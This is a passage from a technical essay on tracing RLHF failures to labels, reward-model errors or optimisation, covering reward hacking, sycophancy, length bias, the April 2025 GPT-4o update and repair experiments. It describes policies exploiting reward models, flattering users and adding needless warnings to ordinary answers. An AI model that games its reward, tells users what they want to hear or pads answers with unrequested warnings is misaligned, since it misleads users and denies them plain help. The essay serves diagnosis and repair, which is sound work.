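| No examples found | No examples found | Stays at zero | The reward model extrapolated badly to unfamiliar responses |

The raters' choices count as an error only if the chosen responses were worse. Long or agreeable answers are often better, so someone has to check a sample of the pairs carefully. If the developers find no examples of the fault, the strength of that evidence depends on how many responses they examined. With none in 3,000 samples, the true rate could still be up to about 1 in 1,000. The invented exploit discussed earlier started well below that, at 1 in 100,000 responses, and rose to 6.4%.

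### When does optimisation make a behaviour more common?

Shapira and colleagues give an exact answer for the optimal policy under a KL penalty. Let g be 1 if a response shows the behaviour and 0 otherwise, and let t = 1/β, as before. With r as the proxy reward and Z as the average of e^(t·r) under the starting policy,

E_π[g] − E_π0[g] = Cov_π0(g, e^(t·r))/Z.

This has the same form as the earlier identity for the gap, with a behaviour in place of the reward model's error. If p is the behaviour's share of the starting policy's responses to a prompt, the covariance simplifies to

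change in share = p(1 − p)(m1 − m0)/Z,

where m1 is the average of e^(t·r) among responses with the behaviour and m0 is the average among the rest. The behaviour becomes more common exactly when m1 is larger than m0.

When optimisation is weak, e^(t·r) is close to 1 + t·r, and the change in p is approximately t·p(1 − p) times the difference in mean reward. If 30% of answers agree with a user's false belief and these score 0.5 points higher on average, optimisation at t = 0.1 adds about 1 percentage point to their share. If the starting policy is confident in its own knowledge, p is close to zero and so is p(1 − p), from which Shapira and colleagues infer that such a policy is protected. That holds for moderate scores, but a rare response with a high enough score can still come to dominate.

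The exponential gives extra weight to the highest scores, so strong optimisation can favour the type of answer with the lower average score. Shapira and colleagues prove this with a case in which agreement scores higher on average but a few corrections score higher still. The reverse case, in which agreement scores lower on average but a few agreeing answers score highest, is more worrying. Suppose that every correction scores 1, while 99% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 1% score 10. Agreement then scores 0.9 points lower on average. If 30% of answers agree at the start, that share falls to 27% at t = 0.2, but rises to 39% at t = 0.5 and 97% at t = 1.

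Best-of-n behaves similarly. The corresponding formula is

change in share = n · Cov_π0(g, u^(n−1)),

where u is the fraction of the starting policy's responses that score no higher. In the same example, agreement falls to 2% at n = 4, then climbs to 17% at n = 64 and 95% at n = 1,000. A developer who stopped at n = 16 would conclude that the reward model discourages agreement. The mean gap could miss the danger too, because a sample of 64 agreeing answers has a 53% chance of including none of the high-scoring ones.

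Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that stops agreement from growing, which is log(m1/m0)/t whenever that is positive. In the example, no penalty is needed at t = 0.2, but 0.8 points are needed at t = 0.5 and 4.4 points at t = 1. A penalty chosen under weak optimisation would therefore be too small under strong optimisation. They did not test the penalty experimentally.

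### From the labels to the reward gap

The same paper relates the gap in mean reward to the log-odds that a labeller prefers the agreeing response in a pair to the correcting one. The average of these log-odds over the pairs equals the gap if the Bradley–Terry model describes the labellers exactly and the comparisons are unlimited.

Even a mild preference can therefore have a large effect. Suppose labellers choose the agreeing response 56% of the time and the score depends only on agreement. The score gap between agreeing and disagreeing responses is only 0.24 points, but at β = 0.1 the optimal policy raises agreement from 30% of answers to 83%.

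However, the share of pairs in which raters chose agreement does not always predict the sign of the gap. Suppose nine tenths of agreeing answers win 60% of their comparisons with corrections and the rest win only 1%. Raters then choose agreement in 54% of pairs, but agreeing answers score 0.09 points lower than corrections on average, because the few that lose heavily pull the average down more than the many narrow wins raise it. When Bradley–Terry does not describe the labellers, even the average log-odds can have the wrong sign. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which the average log-odds is +0.32 and the gap in mean reward is −0.07. Developers therefore need to measure both the labels and the scores.

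### How common is a reward gap in favour of agreement?

Shapira and colleagues tested the theory with questions from SycophancyEval, a benchmark that Sharma, Tong and colleagues released in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). Sycophancy here means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of the truth. The questions came from sources such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA, two tests of factual knowledge. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged a correct answer by asking "Are you sure?"

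Each prompt had 64 responses generated under an instruction to support the user's view and 64 under an instruction to be accurate. Three public reward models, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored the responses. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the responses meant to support the user's view had the higher average score. This share was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the answer.

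This is weaker evidence of a general preference for agreement than it may seem. A reward model that could detect neither agreement nor truth would favour agreement on about half of the prompts, whereas these reward models favoured corrections on most of them. The two instructions may also have produced responses that differed in confidence, warmth or length, which Shapira and colleagues acknowledge they did not control for. Because the instructions fixed the proportions of the two kinds of response, the samples also differ from what a starting policy would write without them.

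They then applied best-of-n to an openly available Llama 3 model. As n grew, sycophancy increased on prompts where agreement had the higher average score and decreased on the others. The gap predicted the direction of drift for both groups of prompts, but they do not report how well its size predicted the amount. This result partly follows from the test's design, since the reward model that defined the groups also selected the answers. The test does show that the gap carried over to responses from a different language model.

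A PPO-trained version of the same Llama model was more sycophantic than the starting version over the full set of prompts. This result is less informative because the PPO version was an existing public model, presumably trained against a different reward model. None of the experiments examined the preference comparisons used to train the three reward models, so they trace the fault to the models' scores but don't show whether the labels already favoured it.

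### Length before and after training

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) traced length through all the stages. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT has human judgements of answers to general questions, Stack has technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD has dialogues in which a language model wrote deliberately better and worse replies.

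| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longer response preferred in the data | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and score, same prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average length in the comparisons (tokens) | 169 | 236 | 45 |
| Average length, starting policy | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average length after PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of reward gain not explained by length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

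The data and the scores both favoured longer responses before PPO, and PPO then made the responses longer. To calculate the last row, Singhal and colleagues grouped responses by length in steps of 20 tokens and measured how much the reward rose within each group. On WebGPT, few responses from before training were similar in length to those from after it, so the 2.0% figure is imprecise. With a stronger KL penalty, which kept the lengths closer, the figure was 15.1%.

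The correlations look far stronger than the preferences in the data, but that alone does not show that the reward models exaggerated the raters' taste, because a reward model that has learned a weak preference perfectly may still rank the longer response first every time. The training pairs that the reward models got badly wrong are better evidence of overreliance on length. In the overwhelming majority of them, raters preferred the shorter response, but the reward model confidently scored the longer one higher.

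Singhal and colleagues also removed comparisons until longer and shorter responses won equally often at each difference in length. The correlation between length and score fell to −0.13 on WebGPT and −0.09 on Stack, so the imbalance in the labels was its main source on those two datasets. On WebGPT, accuracy also fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, which suggests that the reward model had learned little besides length. On RLCD the correlation stayed at 0.62, so the imbalance cannot have been its only source.

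The average lengths also suggest that optimisation doesn't always move a policy away from familiar text. On WebGPT, the starting policy's answers were much shorter than those in the comparisons. Their average length rose from 100 to 230 tokens, and more than half of that increase brought it closer to the comparison average, while the rest took it past that average. On RLCD, the starting policy's replies were already longer than the comparison average, and PPO lengthened them to about twice that average.

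It is unclear how much of the growth in length was a fault. Prompted language models, used as simulated annotators, preferred the PPO policies to the starting policies 58% to 63% of the time. Policies trained on a reward that depended only on length did about as well, at 56% to 64%. Either the longer answers were better or the annotators had a length bias of their own.

### Separating a feature from its companions

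Raters who often chose long or technical answers may not have valued the length or the jargon, because such answers may also be more complete or more expert. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) addressed this with pairs of responses that differ mainly in one feature: length, list-like structure, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to add the feature, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions carried any side effects of rewriting. For each feature, three people judged 100 pairs, and the majority choice served as the human preference.

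They tested four reward models, all trained on Skywork, a widely used collection of preference datasets, and three language models prompted to act as judges. Averaged over all five features, the models' choices differed from the human majority's on 39.4% of pairs. A feature's presence had an average correlation of +0.36 with a reward model's choices and −0.12 with people's.

A strong preference in the training data is not necessarily a fault. In 2,500 of the training pairs, when only one response had a list-like structure, raters chose it 65.5% of the time. The reward models also heavily favoured structure, but they disagreed with the new human judges on only about 15% of pairs because those judges liked structure too. For jargon, the training raters chose the technical answer only 54.4% of the time, yet the reward models disagreed with the new judges on more than half of the pairs.

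A plausible explanation for the jargon result is that technical language often accompanied better answers in the training data, and the reward models learned to reward the language itself. The imbalance may also be partly due to chance. If 500 of the 2,500 pairs differed in jargon, 54.4% would be only about two standard errors above half. Either way, the error was present before optimisation, because the test responses did not come from a policy trained against these reward models. Something similar may explain the lists in the chatbot experiment by Eisenstein and colleagues, which were equally common among preferred and rejected replies but became more common during training.

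### Agreement before and after training

To study sycophancy in human preference data, Sharma and colleagues used GPT-4 to label 15,000 response pairs from Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset on 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's views. A logistic regression on these features correctly predicted the raters' choices in 71.3% of held-out pairs, about the same accuracy as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

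With the other features held constant, a single feature changed a response's chance of winning by up to about 6 percentage points. Agreement with the user was consistently among the most predictive features, but raters also favoured truthful answers. This analysis did not separate agreement with true beliefs from agreement with false ones.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) made that separation in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. For 41,783 interactions from three datasets, they used a language model to classify the user's claim and rate how strongly each response endorsed it. In HH-RLHF, paid workers were asked to judge responses as if they had written the requests themselves. The Chatbot Arena votes came from real users, and the Community Alignment judgements came from annotators recruited in five countries. The margin in the table is the percentage of pairs in which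 the preferred response was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is appropriate because the users were right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a reward model could still learn from such data that agreement is good in general. In Chatbot Arena, raters also favoured agreement with some invalid claims, so a developer using those votes would have reason to suspect the labels. But unlike the regression by Sharma and colleagues, the classifier did not separate agreement from other qualities of the response.

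Shapira and colleagues conjecture that bias is greater when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, since that person may share the mistake. This would help explain the difference between datasets. The Chatbot Arena figure fits, but the datasets differ in too many other ways for the comparison to test the conjecture.

The evidence on what optimisation adds is mixed. Sharma and colleagues tracked sycophancy in Claude 2, an Anthropic chatbot, during reinforcement learning. Two kinds increased: tailoring feedback to the user's opinion of a text, and repeating the user's mistakes. Both were present before reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or fine-tuning on demonstrations had probably contributed.

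"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" also used the Claude 2 reward model for best-of-n sampling, selecting among up to 32 responses from an earlier Claude model. Selection made responses that repeated users' mistakes less common, whereas reinforcement learning against the same reward model had made them more common. The two experiments used different starting models and prompts, which may explain the difference. A best-of-n test therefore needs to use the same starting policy as the failed run, and similar prompts.

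Sharma and colleagues found that the Claude 2 reward model scored a sycophantic answer to a user's misconception above a plain correction 95% of the time. But they had used a related reward model to pick each sycophantic answer from 4,096 candidates, and the plain corrections gave no details. The result shows that a persuasive falsehood can outscore a terse correction, but it doesn't measure how often the reward model misranks ordinary answers. When the corrections included explanations, the sycophantic answer scored higher 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions and less often on easier ones.

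Growth during training is clearest in an experiment without human labels. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several responses to each prompt. The rewards came from a language-model judge prompted to emphasise either a value, such as supportiveness, or its opposite. The researchers had selected 20 values likely to make the judge reward agreement.

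The difference in inappropriate agreement between policies trained under the two kinds of instruction grew from 0.34 percentage points at step 10 to 1.66 at step 500 and 2.95 at step 1,000. By the end, it had the same sign for all 20 values chosen to produce the effect. This is what we would expect if training amplified an existing preference, although the effect was small even for these values. For 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train any policy on the human comparisons they had audited, so no experiment here traces one dataset from its labels to a sycophantic policy.

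### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. The company began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including new ways of using feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that the changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

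Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who received the update in a trial seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy, so we can't tell from the good results whether the fault was already present in the reward signals or appeared only as training progressed.

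OpenAI said that user feedback can favour agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Both explanations suggest that the ratings already favoured the fault, but the change in weights could have been just as important. When a reward is a weighted sum of signals, its mean gap is the same weighted sum of their gaps. Suppose the primary signal scores agreement with false beliefs 1 point lower than correction, and the feedback signal scores it 1 point higher. With weights of 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.4 on feedback, the total gap is −0.2, and at β = 0.2 agreement falls from 30% of answers to 14%. If the weights are swapped, the gap is +0.2 and agreement rises to 54%. The change in weights is enough to cause this rise, without either signal becoming less accurate or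 the policy finding unfamiliar text to exploit.

Memory could have contributed without any change in training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a matching profile of the user directly before a question, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 percentage points on average across 14 finished models. OpenAI reported that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly.

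Outsiders can't determine the cause without knowing how users had rated answers that agreed with them and answers that corrected them on similar questions, how the old and new reward signals scored the previous model's responses, and what happened when OpenAI trained with each change alone. OpenAI's public accounts include none of these results, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

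### Good features taken too far

Backward tracing can mislead when raters rightly preferred a feature that is harmful only in excess. Suppose each relevant detail improves an answer up to the eighth, and each one after that makes it one point worse. The number of details in the starting policy's answers follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of three, and the reward model adds one point per detail without limit.

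| t | Average number of details | Answers with more than eight | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 0.4% | 3.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.9 | 6% | 4.7 |
| 1 | 8.2 | 43% | 5.7 |
| 1.5 | 13.4 | 92% | 2.4 |

If the developers describe the fault only as "too much detail" and trace detail in general, all three measurements come out positive: raters chose the more detailed answer, the reward model scores it higher, and best-of-n selects for it. The developers would then wrongly conclude that optimisation had amplified an error in the labels. The raters' choices were correct, and the reward model misranks only about one in 6,000 pairs from the starting policy.

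The policy moved towards long lists of details because the reward model had learned from the comparisons, correctly, that more detail was better within the usual range. Without that preference in the data, optimisation would not have pushed the policy to add details, so this is not a pure case of extrapolation either.

Developers can reduce the problem by measuring how much of a feature an answer has, rather than whether it has the feature at all. For example, they can compare answers with four and eight details, then eight and twelve, to find the point at which people stop preferring more detail but the score keeps rising. If the original comparisons include plenty of answers beyond that point, the labels or the reward model's fit to them are at fault. If they include almost none, the preference came from the data, and the harm came from extending it beyond the range the data covered.

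## Which repair removes the fault, and what does that say about its cause?

Advice on reward models usually starts with a cause and recommends a remedy. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends fact-checking and expert labels when raters preferred fluent wrong answers, and repeated data collection when the policy produces unusual outputs. Developers who do not know the cause can work backwards by trying several remedies and seeing which one works. This test takes the most compute, because each remedy requires training another policy, but it is the only one that shows whether removing a suspected error removes the fault.

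### Three repairs with the same budget

Suppose the developers can pay for 5,000 judgements per repair. They train three new reward models from the same initial weights as the original:

- For *corrected labels*, careful labellers rejudge 5,000 old comparisons, and their choices replace the old ones. These should be comparisons in which only one response has the fault, because a random 5,000 out of 65,000 would leave most wrong labels in place.
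- For *more old labels*, the original labellers judge 5,000 further pairs from the old source.
- For *on-policy labels*, the original labellers judge 5,000 pairs that include the optimised policy's outputs.

The developers then train a policy against each reward model, starting from the same policy each time. They also need a run with a reward model that differs from the original only in its random seed, because switching reward models may itself interrupt an exploit, as it may in the importance-weighted retraining of Ackermann and colleagues.

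The extra old-style labels are also a control. As Coste and colleagues note, more training data, whatever its source, can reduce overoptimisation. A reward model trained with added on-policy labels therefore has to outperform one trained with an equal number of added old-style labels, not just the original reward model.

| The fault disappears with | Explanation this supports |
|---|---|
| Corrected labels only | The old labels favoured the fault |
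| More old labels | The old sample had too few relevant examples |
| On-policy labels only | The reward model failed on responses that its comparisons lacked |
| Every new reward model, including the new seed | One reward model had an accidental error |
| None of them | The labellers all share the error, the reward model cannot represent the difference, or policy training itself causes the fault |

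### Comparing policies that have moved equally far

A repair changes both how far and in what direction the policy moves, so comparing the final policies can mislead. The earlier example with good, padded and exploitative answers shows by how much. Suppose corrected labels lower the score for padding from 1.5 to 0 but leave the exploit at 10, because the old comparisons contained no exploits. On-policy labels from the original, hurried labellers lower the exploit's score to −5 but leave padding at 1.5. Careful on-policy labels correct both scores. More old labels change neither score if they also contain no exploits. The table compares the policies at a KL divergence of 0.3 nats.

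| Reward model | Padded answers | Exploits | Mean true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, or more old labels | 39% | 3.8% | 0.38 |
| Corrected labels | 15% | 3.4% | 0.65 |
| On-policy labels, hurried | 68% | almost none | 0.32 |
| On-policy labels, careful | 1% | almost none | 0.99 |

At equal divergence, the policy trained on hurried on-policy labels is worse than the original, because without exploits all of its movement goes into padding. If the developers had instead kept the penalty weight at β = 1, the hurried labels would have looked like a success, with a true reward of 0.59 compared with 0.23 for the original. At that weight, the policy trained on them moves only 0.03 nats from its starting point, while the original moves 0.52.

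Matching policies on KL divergence can mislead, because some of the divergence may come from a harmless habit, such as a polite opening phrase. The policy can then show less of the fault at 0.3 nats although nothing has been repaired. The developers should therefore also compare policies at equal proxy gain, measured in standard deviations of each reward model's scores on the starting policy's responses. An equal gain is not always possible. In the example, the original proxy reward has risen by 0.39 points at 0.3 nats, but no policy can gain more than 0.35 once the exploit is scored correctly. It is safer to save checkpoints throughout each run and compare them at a gain that every run reaches.

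The last row of the table shows why a successful repair does not prove a cause. Careful on-policy labels cut padding from 39% to 1%, but this does not show that optimisation created the problem. Padding already made up 30% of the starting policy's answers, and the reward model misranked it from the beginning. The new labels corrected this old error because the new outputs also contained padding.

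Using the same labellers for old and new responses helps prevent this mistake. The developers can also test the repaired reward model on old held-out pairs whose responses differ in the fault. If accuracy has risen on those pairs, the new labels corrected an error on familiar responses. If it has risen only on the optimised policy's outputs, exploitation is the better explanation.

### Does on-policy data do more than extra old data?

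*The Flip Side of RLHF* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of continuing to train a 3-billion-parameter reward model. One used a fixed set of preference pairs. The other, called SAVE, used responses from a policy while that policy was training. SAVE samples 16 responses to each prompt and predicts their average score. It treats responses that score clearly above the prediction as good and those clearly below it as bad, then trains the reward model to separate them.

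The reward model averaged 76.0% accuracy on six benchmarks at first and 76.4% after more training on fixed pairs. SAVE raised the average to 76.7% with one policy and 77.3% with a stronger one. Across three reinforcement learning algorithms and both policies, the results ranged from 76.4% to 77.3%, so the gains over the original were consistent but small.

A further control used SAVE with a frozen policy, so every response came from the starting policy. The averages were 76.4% and 76.5%. Updating the policy therefore added 0.3 and 0.8 points, mostly on JudgeBench. On the other five benchmarks, it added about 0.1 and 0.3 points. With the weaker policy, the score on one benchmark of human preferences fell from 68.4% to 67.5%.

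SAVE uses no new judgements, because its labels come from the reward model's own scores. If the reward model overrates padded answers, SAVE labels them as good and reinforces the error. Its success is therefore weak evidence about which errors human labels on the same outputs would correct. The method of deriving labels also mattered a great deal. A simpler method, which paired the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses to each prompt, left the average at 76.0% and 76.1%. In one case it widened the gap between the scores of two equally correct answers, "Color cinematography" and "Color motion-picture photography".

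Wang and colleagues also trained a fresh policy against the improved reward model. This policy won 54.2% of length-adjusted comparisons on AlpacaEval 2, a test of open-ended instructions, compared with 51.7% for a policy trained against the original reward model. They did not train a policy against the reward model trained on additional fixed pairs, so this result cannot show that the on-policy responses were necessary.

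*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* includes that missing run. Its method, R2M, gives the reward model the policy's hidden states, which are its internal activations for each response. After every policy update, R2M retrains a small part of the reward model on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. The table gives win rates for policies trained with GRPO, and those for the dialogue task are adjusted for length.

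| Reward model | Dialogue, Qwen 2.5 3B | Dialogue, Llama 3 8B | Reddit summaries, Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 22.7 | 29.5 | 75.2 |
| More training on fixed pairs | 22.9 | 31.5 | 66.3 |
| Updates on policy outputs, no hidden states | 23.5 | 32.0 | 67.0 |
| R2M | 25.8 | 35.6 | 81.0 |

The on-policy responses seem to have helped little on their own. Updating the reward model's scoring layer on them gave results within a point of those from more training on fixed pairs, and most of R2M's advantage appeared only with the hidden states. Like SAVE, R2M takes its labels from the reward model's own scores.

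R2M also raised accuracy on ordinary held-out preference pairs, from 72.3% to 77.4% with one policy and 78.6% with the other. The better policies could therefore result from R2M following the policy's changing outputs, as it was designed to do, or from it ranking familiar responses more accurately.

The paper's example of the apologetic policy appears to show both failures, one after the other, because the reward model had already learned to favour apologies when the policy began to exploit that preference. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) describes the same sequence more generally, with reward models memorising errors in noisy labels and policies then amplifying them. In such a case, either corrected labels or on-policy labels could remove the fault. The apology example has no measurements, so it does not show which repair would have been enough.

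### Four rounds of new labels

Labelling the policy's outputs, with humans or a gold model, can correct errors that the reward model's own scores would reinforce. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) repeated the training cycle four times. In each round they sampled pairs of responses to 1,000 instructions from the latest policy, labelled them with a gold reward model, trained a 70-million-parameter proxy reward model, and optimised a small policy with PPO.

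The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed below its starting level once divergence passed about 200 nats. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at high divergence. Improvement slowed after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained.

Wolf and colleagues compared three ways of using the accumulated data. Pooling all of it worked best, but using only the latest 1,000 comparisons or sampling from every round also prevented the collapse. These two methods kept the dataset no larger than the first reward model's and used the same gold labeller, but the labelled responses were different. This is good evidence that the first policy had exploited the reward model's errors on responses missing from its training comparisons.

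The extra benefit of pooling is harder to interpret because pooling may also have corrected ordinary errors. By the fourth round the pool held 4,000 comparisons, and Gao and colleagues had found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 were barely better than chance. The experiment did not include a reward model trained on 4,000 comparisons of the starting policy's responses, which would have tested this explanation.

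Restarting each round from the original policy was the most reliable option. When researchers continued from the previous round's policy, the average gold reward never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, because prolonged optimisation had left the policy with too little variety to recover. Averaging the old and new policies' weights helped, but did not rescue the worst runs. An effective repair could therefore look useless if the experiment continues from the failed policy.

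Combining the proxies from successive rounds, by averaging either their scores or their weights, brought little benefit over the latest proxy alone.

The average scores missed some of the remaining error. Wolf and colleagues also compared the distributions of proxy and gold scores, after standardising each to mean zero and variance one. The distributions moved apart again at high divergence in every round. This comparison can also miss errors because it ignores which response received which score, so a proxy that gave the right set of scores to the wrong responses would appear perfect.

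### What happens when developers correct the labels?

Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, tested how 13 methods of cleaning preference data affect the trained policy. In one method, six public reward models voted on each comparison, and the researchers either removed the pairs where most of the models disagreed with the label or reversed those labels. They then trained Llama 3 8B on each version of the data and scored its responses with a gold reward model.

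| Dataset | Uncleaned | Suspect pairs removed | Suspect labels reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-HH | 6.00 | 7.29 | 7.01 |
| UltraFeedback | 4.11 | 4.25 | 4.03 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 6.32 | 8.48 | 3.18 |
| HelpSteer2 | 6.51 | 6.83 | 5.46 |

Reversing the suspect labels worked less well than removing them on all four datasets, and it halved the score on one. If all the suspect labels had been wrong, reversal should have worked at least as well as removal, because it keeps the information in the pair. Many of the labels were therefore probably right, or at least too uncertain to reverse. If the developers had tried only removal, they might have concluded that the suspect labels were wrong.

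Removing data can also help for reasons unrelated to wrong labels. On PKU-SafeRLHF, keeping only 6,000 prompts selected for variety, without checking the labels, raised the score to 7.17.

These experiments used DPO, which has no separate reward model to repair. Yeh and Li also fine-tuned each starting policy on the preferred responses in its own version of the data, so reversing a label changed the starting policy as well as the later preference training. The experiments fairly test whether cleaning the data helps overall, but they do not isolate the effect of a more accurate reward model.

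*RLTHF* (2025) reports a better result for reversing labels. A model classified 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in a set of Reddit summaries as wrong, and DPO improved the policy more after researchers reversed those labels.

When researchers introduce label errors deliberately, they know which labels are wrong. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes experiments with 10–30% of labels reversed, and a method that adjusts only the comparisons its model contradicts. The resulting policy beat one trained with ordinary DPO on the clean labels. Undoing the deliberate errors could at best have recovered the clean labels, so the method must have helped in another way too, perhaps by correcting errors already in the "clean" labels.

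The paper also identifies a limit on correction when each comparison has only one label. In a simplified model with n comparisons, the method can recover reversed labels only where the difference in quality exceeds roughly log n. This is probably because raters sometimes choose the worse response themselves. Under Bradley–Terry, a rater picks a response that is m points worse with a probability of about e^(−m), so n comparisons should include such choices at margins of up to about log n. For 10,000 comparisons that is 9.2 points, and a reversed label with a smaller margin looks like one of these choices.

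Mistakes that many labellers share are harder still to repair. Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat wrong labels as rare outliers. They prove that their method recovers the underlying reward if the number of outliers grows more slowly than the dataset. When many labellers prefer padded answers, the number of wrong labels grows in proportion to the dataset, so the guarantee does not apply. Developers then need labellers who have been told what to look for.

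### What can less optimisation show?

Early stopping and a stronger KL penalty need no new labels, so developers will often try them first. But both limit the damage from either kind of error, so an improvement does not identify the cause. In the example with padding and exploits, increasing β from 1 to 2 raises the mean true reward from 0.23 to 0.64. If padding were the only error, the same change would still raise it, from 0.59 to 0.65.

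How quickly the fault recedes as β rises is more informative. Doubling β cuts exploits from 6.4% of answers to 0.08%, but it cuts padded answers only from 39% to 35%, compared with 30% under the starting policy. A fault that almost vanishes after a modest increase in β probably depends on rare responses with very high scores, while one that recedes gradually was probably common from the start. This inference can fail when a common behaviour has a few high-scoring examples, as in the earlier case of agreement with false beliefs, so the developers still need to look at the scores.

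Early checkpoints can also show whether the reward model was ever useful. If every checkpoint was worse than the starting policy, the cause could be either the reward model or the training settings. Best-of-2 sampling separates these explanations and takes little compute, because it involves no policy training.

### Reading the tests together

The table combines the tests. "Familiar pairs" are held-out comparisons that differ in the fault, with labels that someone has checked carefully.

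| Pattern of results | Diagnosis it supports | Cheapest next test |
|---|---|---|
| The reward model misranks familiar pairs, and raters usually chose the fault | Error in the labels | Correct a few hundred labels, retrain the reward model and retest it on familiar pairs |
| The reward model misranks familiar pairs, but raters did not favour the fault | Error in learning from the labels | Retrain the reward model with a new seed, then with more old labels |
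| Familiar pairs are ranked well, but best-of-2 makes the fault more common | Mismatch between the comparisons and the starting policy | Label starting-policy pairs that differ in the fault |
| Accuracy is good on familiar and starting-policy pairs but poor on late outputs, with no fall in labellers' agreement | Optimisation-induced divergence | Search the comparisons and starting-policy samples for similar responses |
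| Accuracy and labellers' agreement both fall on late outputs | None yet, since the pairs may simply be harder | Compare late outputs with starting-policy responses and calculate the signed error |
| Ensemble disagreement rises well above its starting level | Probably unfamiliar outputs | Label the outputs with the most disagreement, plus a random sample |
| Ensemble members and labellers agree, but experts find the fault | Error shared by labellers and reward models | Use an answer key or give labellers specific instructions |
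| Less optimisation reduces the fault | Compatible with either failure | Score starting-policy samples and simulate best-of-n |

In an invented example, a developer trains a chatbot with a public preference dataset, and the share of its answers containing needless warnings rises from 12% under the starting policy to 46%. When asked for a pancake recipe, it opens with a paragraph warning about hot pans. Raising β reduces the warnings, but this does not help diagnose the cause.

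The developer begins with 400 existing comparisons in which only one of the two responses contains a needless warning. Raters chose the one with the warning 47% of the time. The reward model is 71% accurate on held-out pairs of this kind and 72% accurate on other pairs. Neither the labels nor the reward model's learning seems to be at fault, so optimisation is probably the cause.

Next, the developer scores samples from the starting policy and simulates best-of-2. The share of answers with warnings rises from 12% to 18%, which means the reward model scores an answer with a warning above one without it about 78% of the time. The reward model therefore clearly favours warnings among the starting policy's ordinary answers, before any training. This conflicts with the result from the held-out pairs, which showed no particular bias towards warnings.

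The tests used different responses, so both results can be right. To check, the developer collects 200 pairs from the starting policy in which only one answer has a warning. Labellers prefer the answer without the warning 70% of the time, and the reward model agrees with them on only 39% of the pairs. Difficulty alone could not push agreement so far below 50%. The cause seems to be the form of the warnings. In the public dataset, they were usually a short sentence at the end, whereas this chatbot puts a long paragraph at the beginning. The reward model had learned to judge the first kind and misjudged the second, and training made the second kind more common.

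If that is right, labels on the starting policy's answers should repair the fault without any examples from the optimised policy. The developer tests this repair alongside the usual three and buys 3,000 judgements for each. Warnings appear in the following shares of answers at equal KL divergence and at equal proxy gain.

| Reward model | Any needless warning | Nothing but warnings |
|---|---|---|
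| Same data, new seed | 46% | 3% |
| More old labels | 44% | 3% |
| Corrected labels | 45% | 3% |
| Labels on the starting policy's answers | 13% | 2% |
| Labels on the optimised policy's answers | 11% | 0% |

Labelling the starting policy's answers removed most of the fault, so the mismatch explains most of it. But answers containing only warnings persisted until labellers had judged the optimised policy's outputs, and the developer found none in 3,000 samples from the starting policy. Exploitation under optimisation is the better diagnosis for these few answers.
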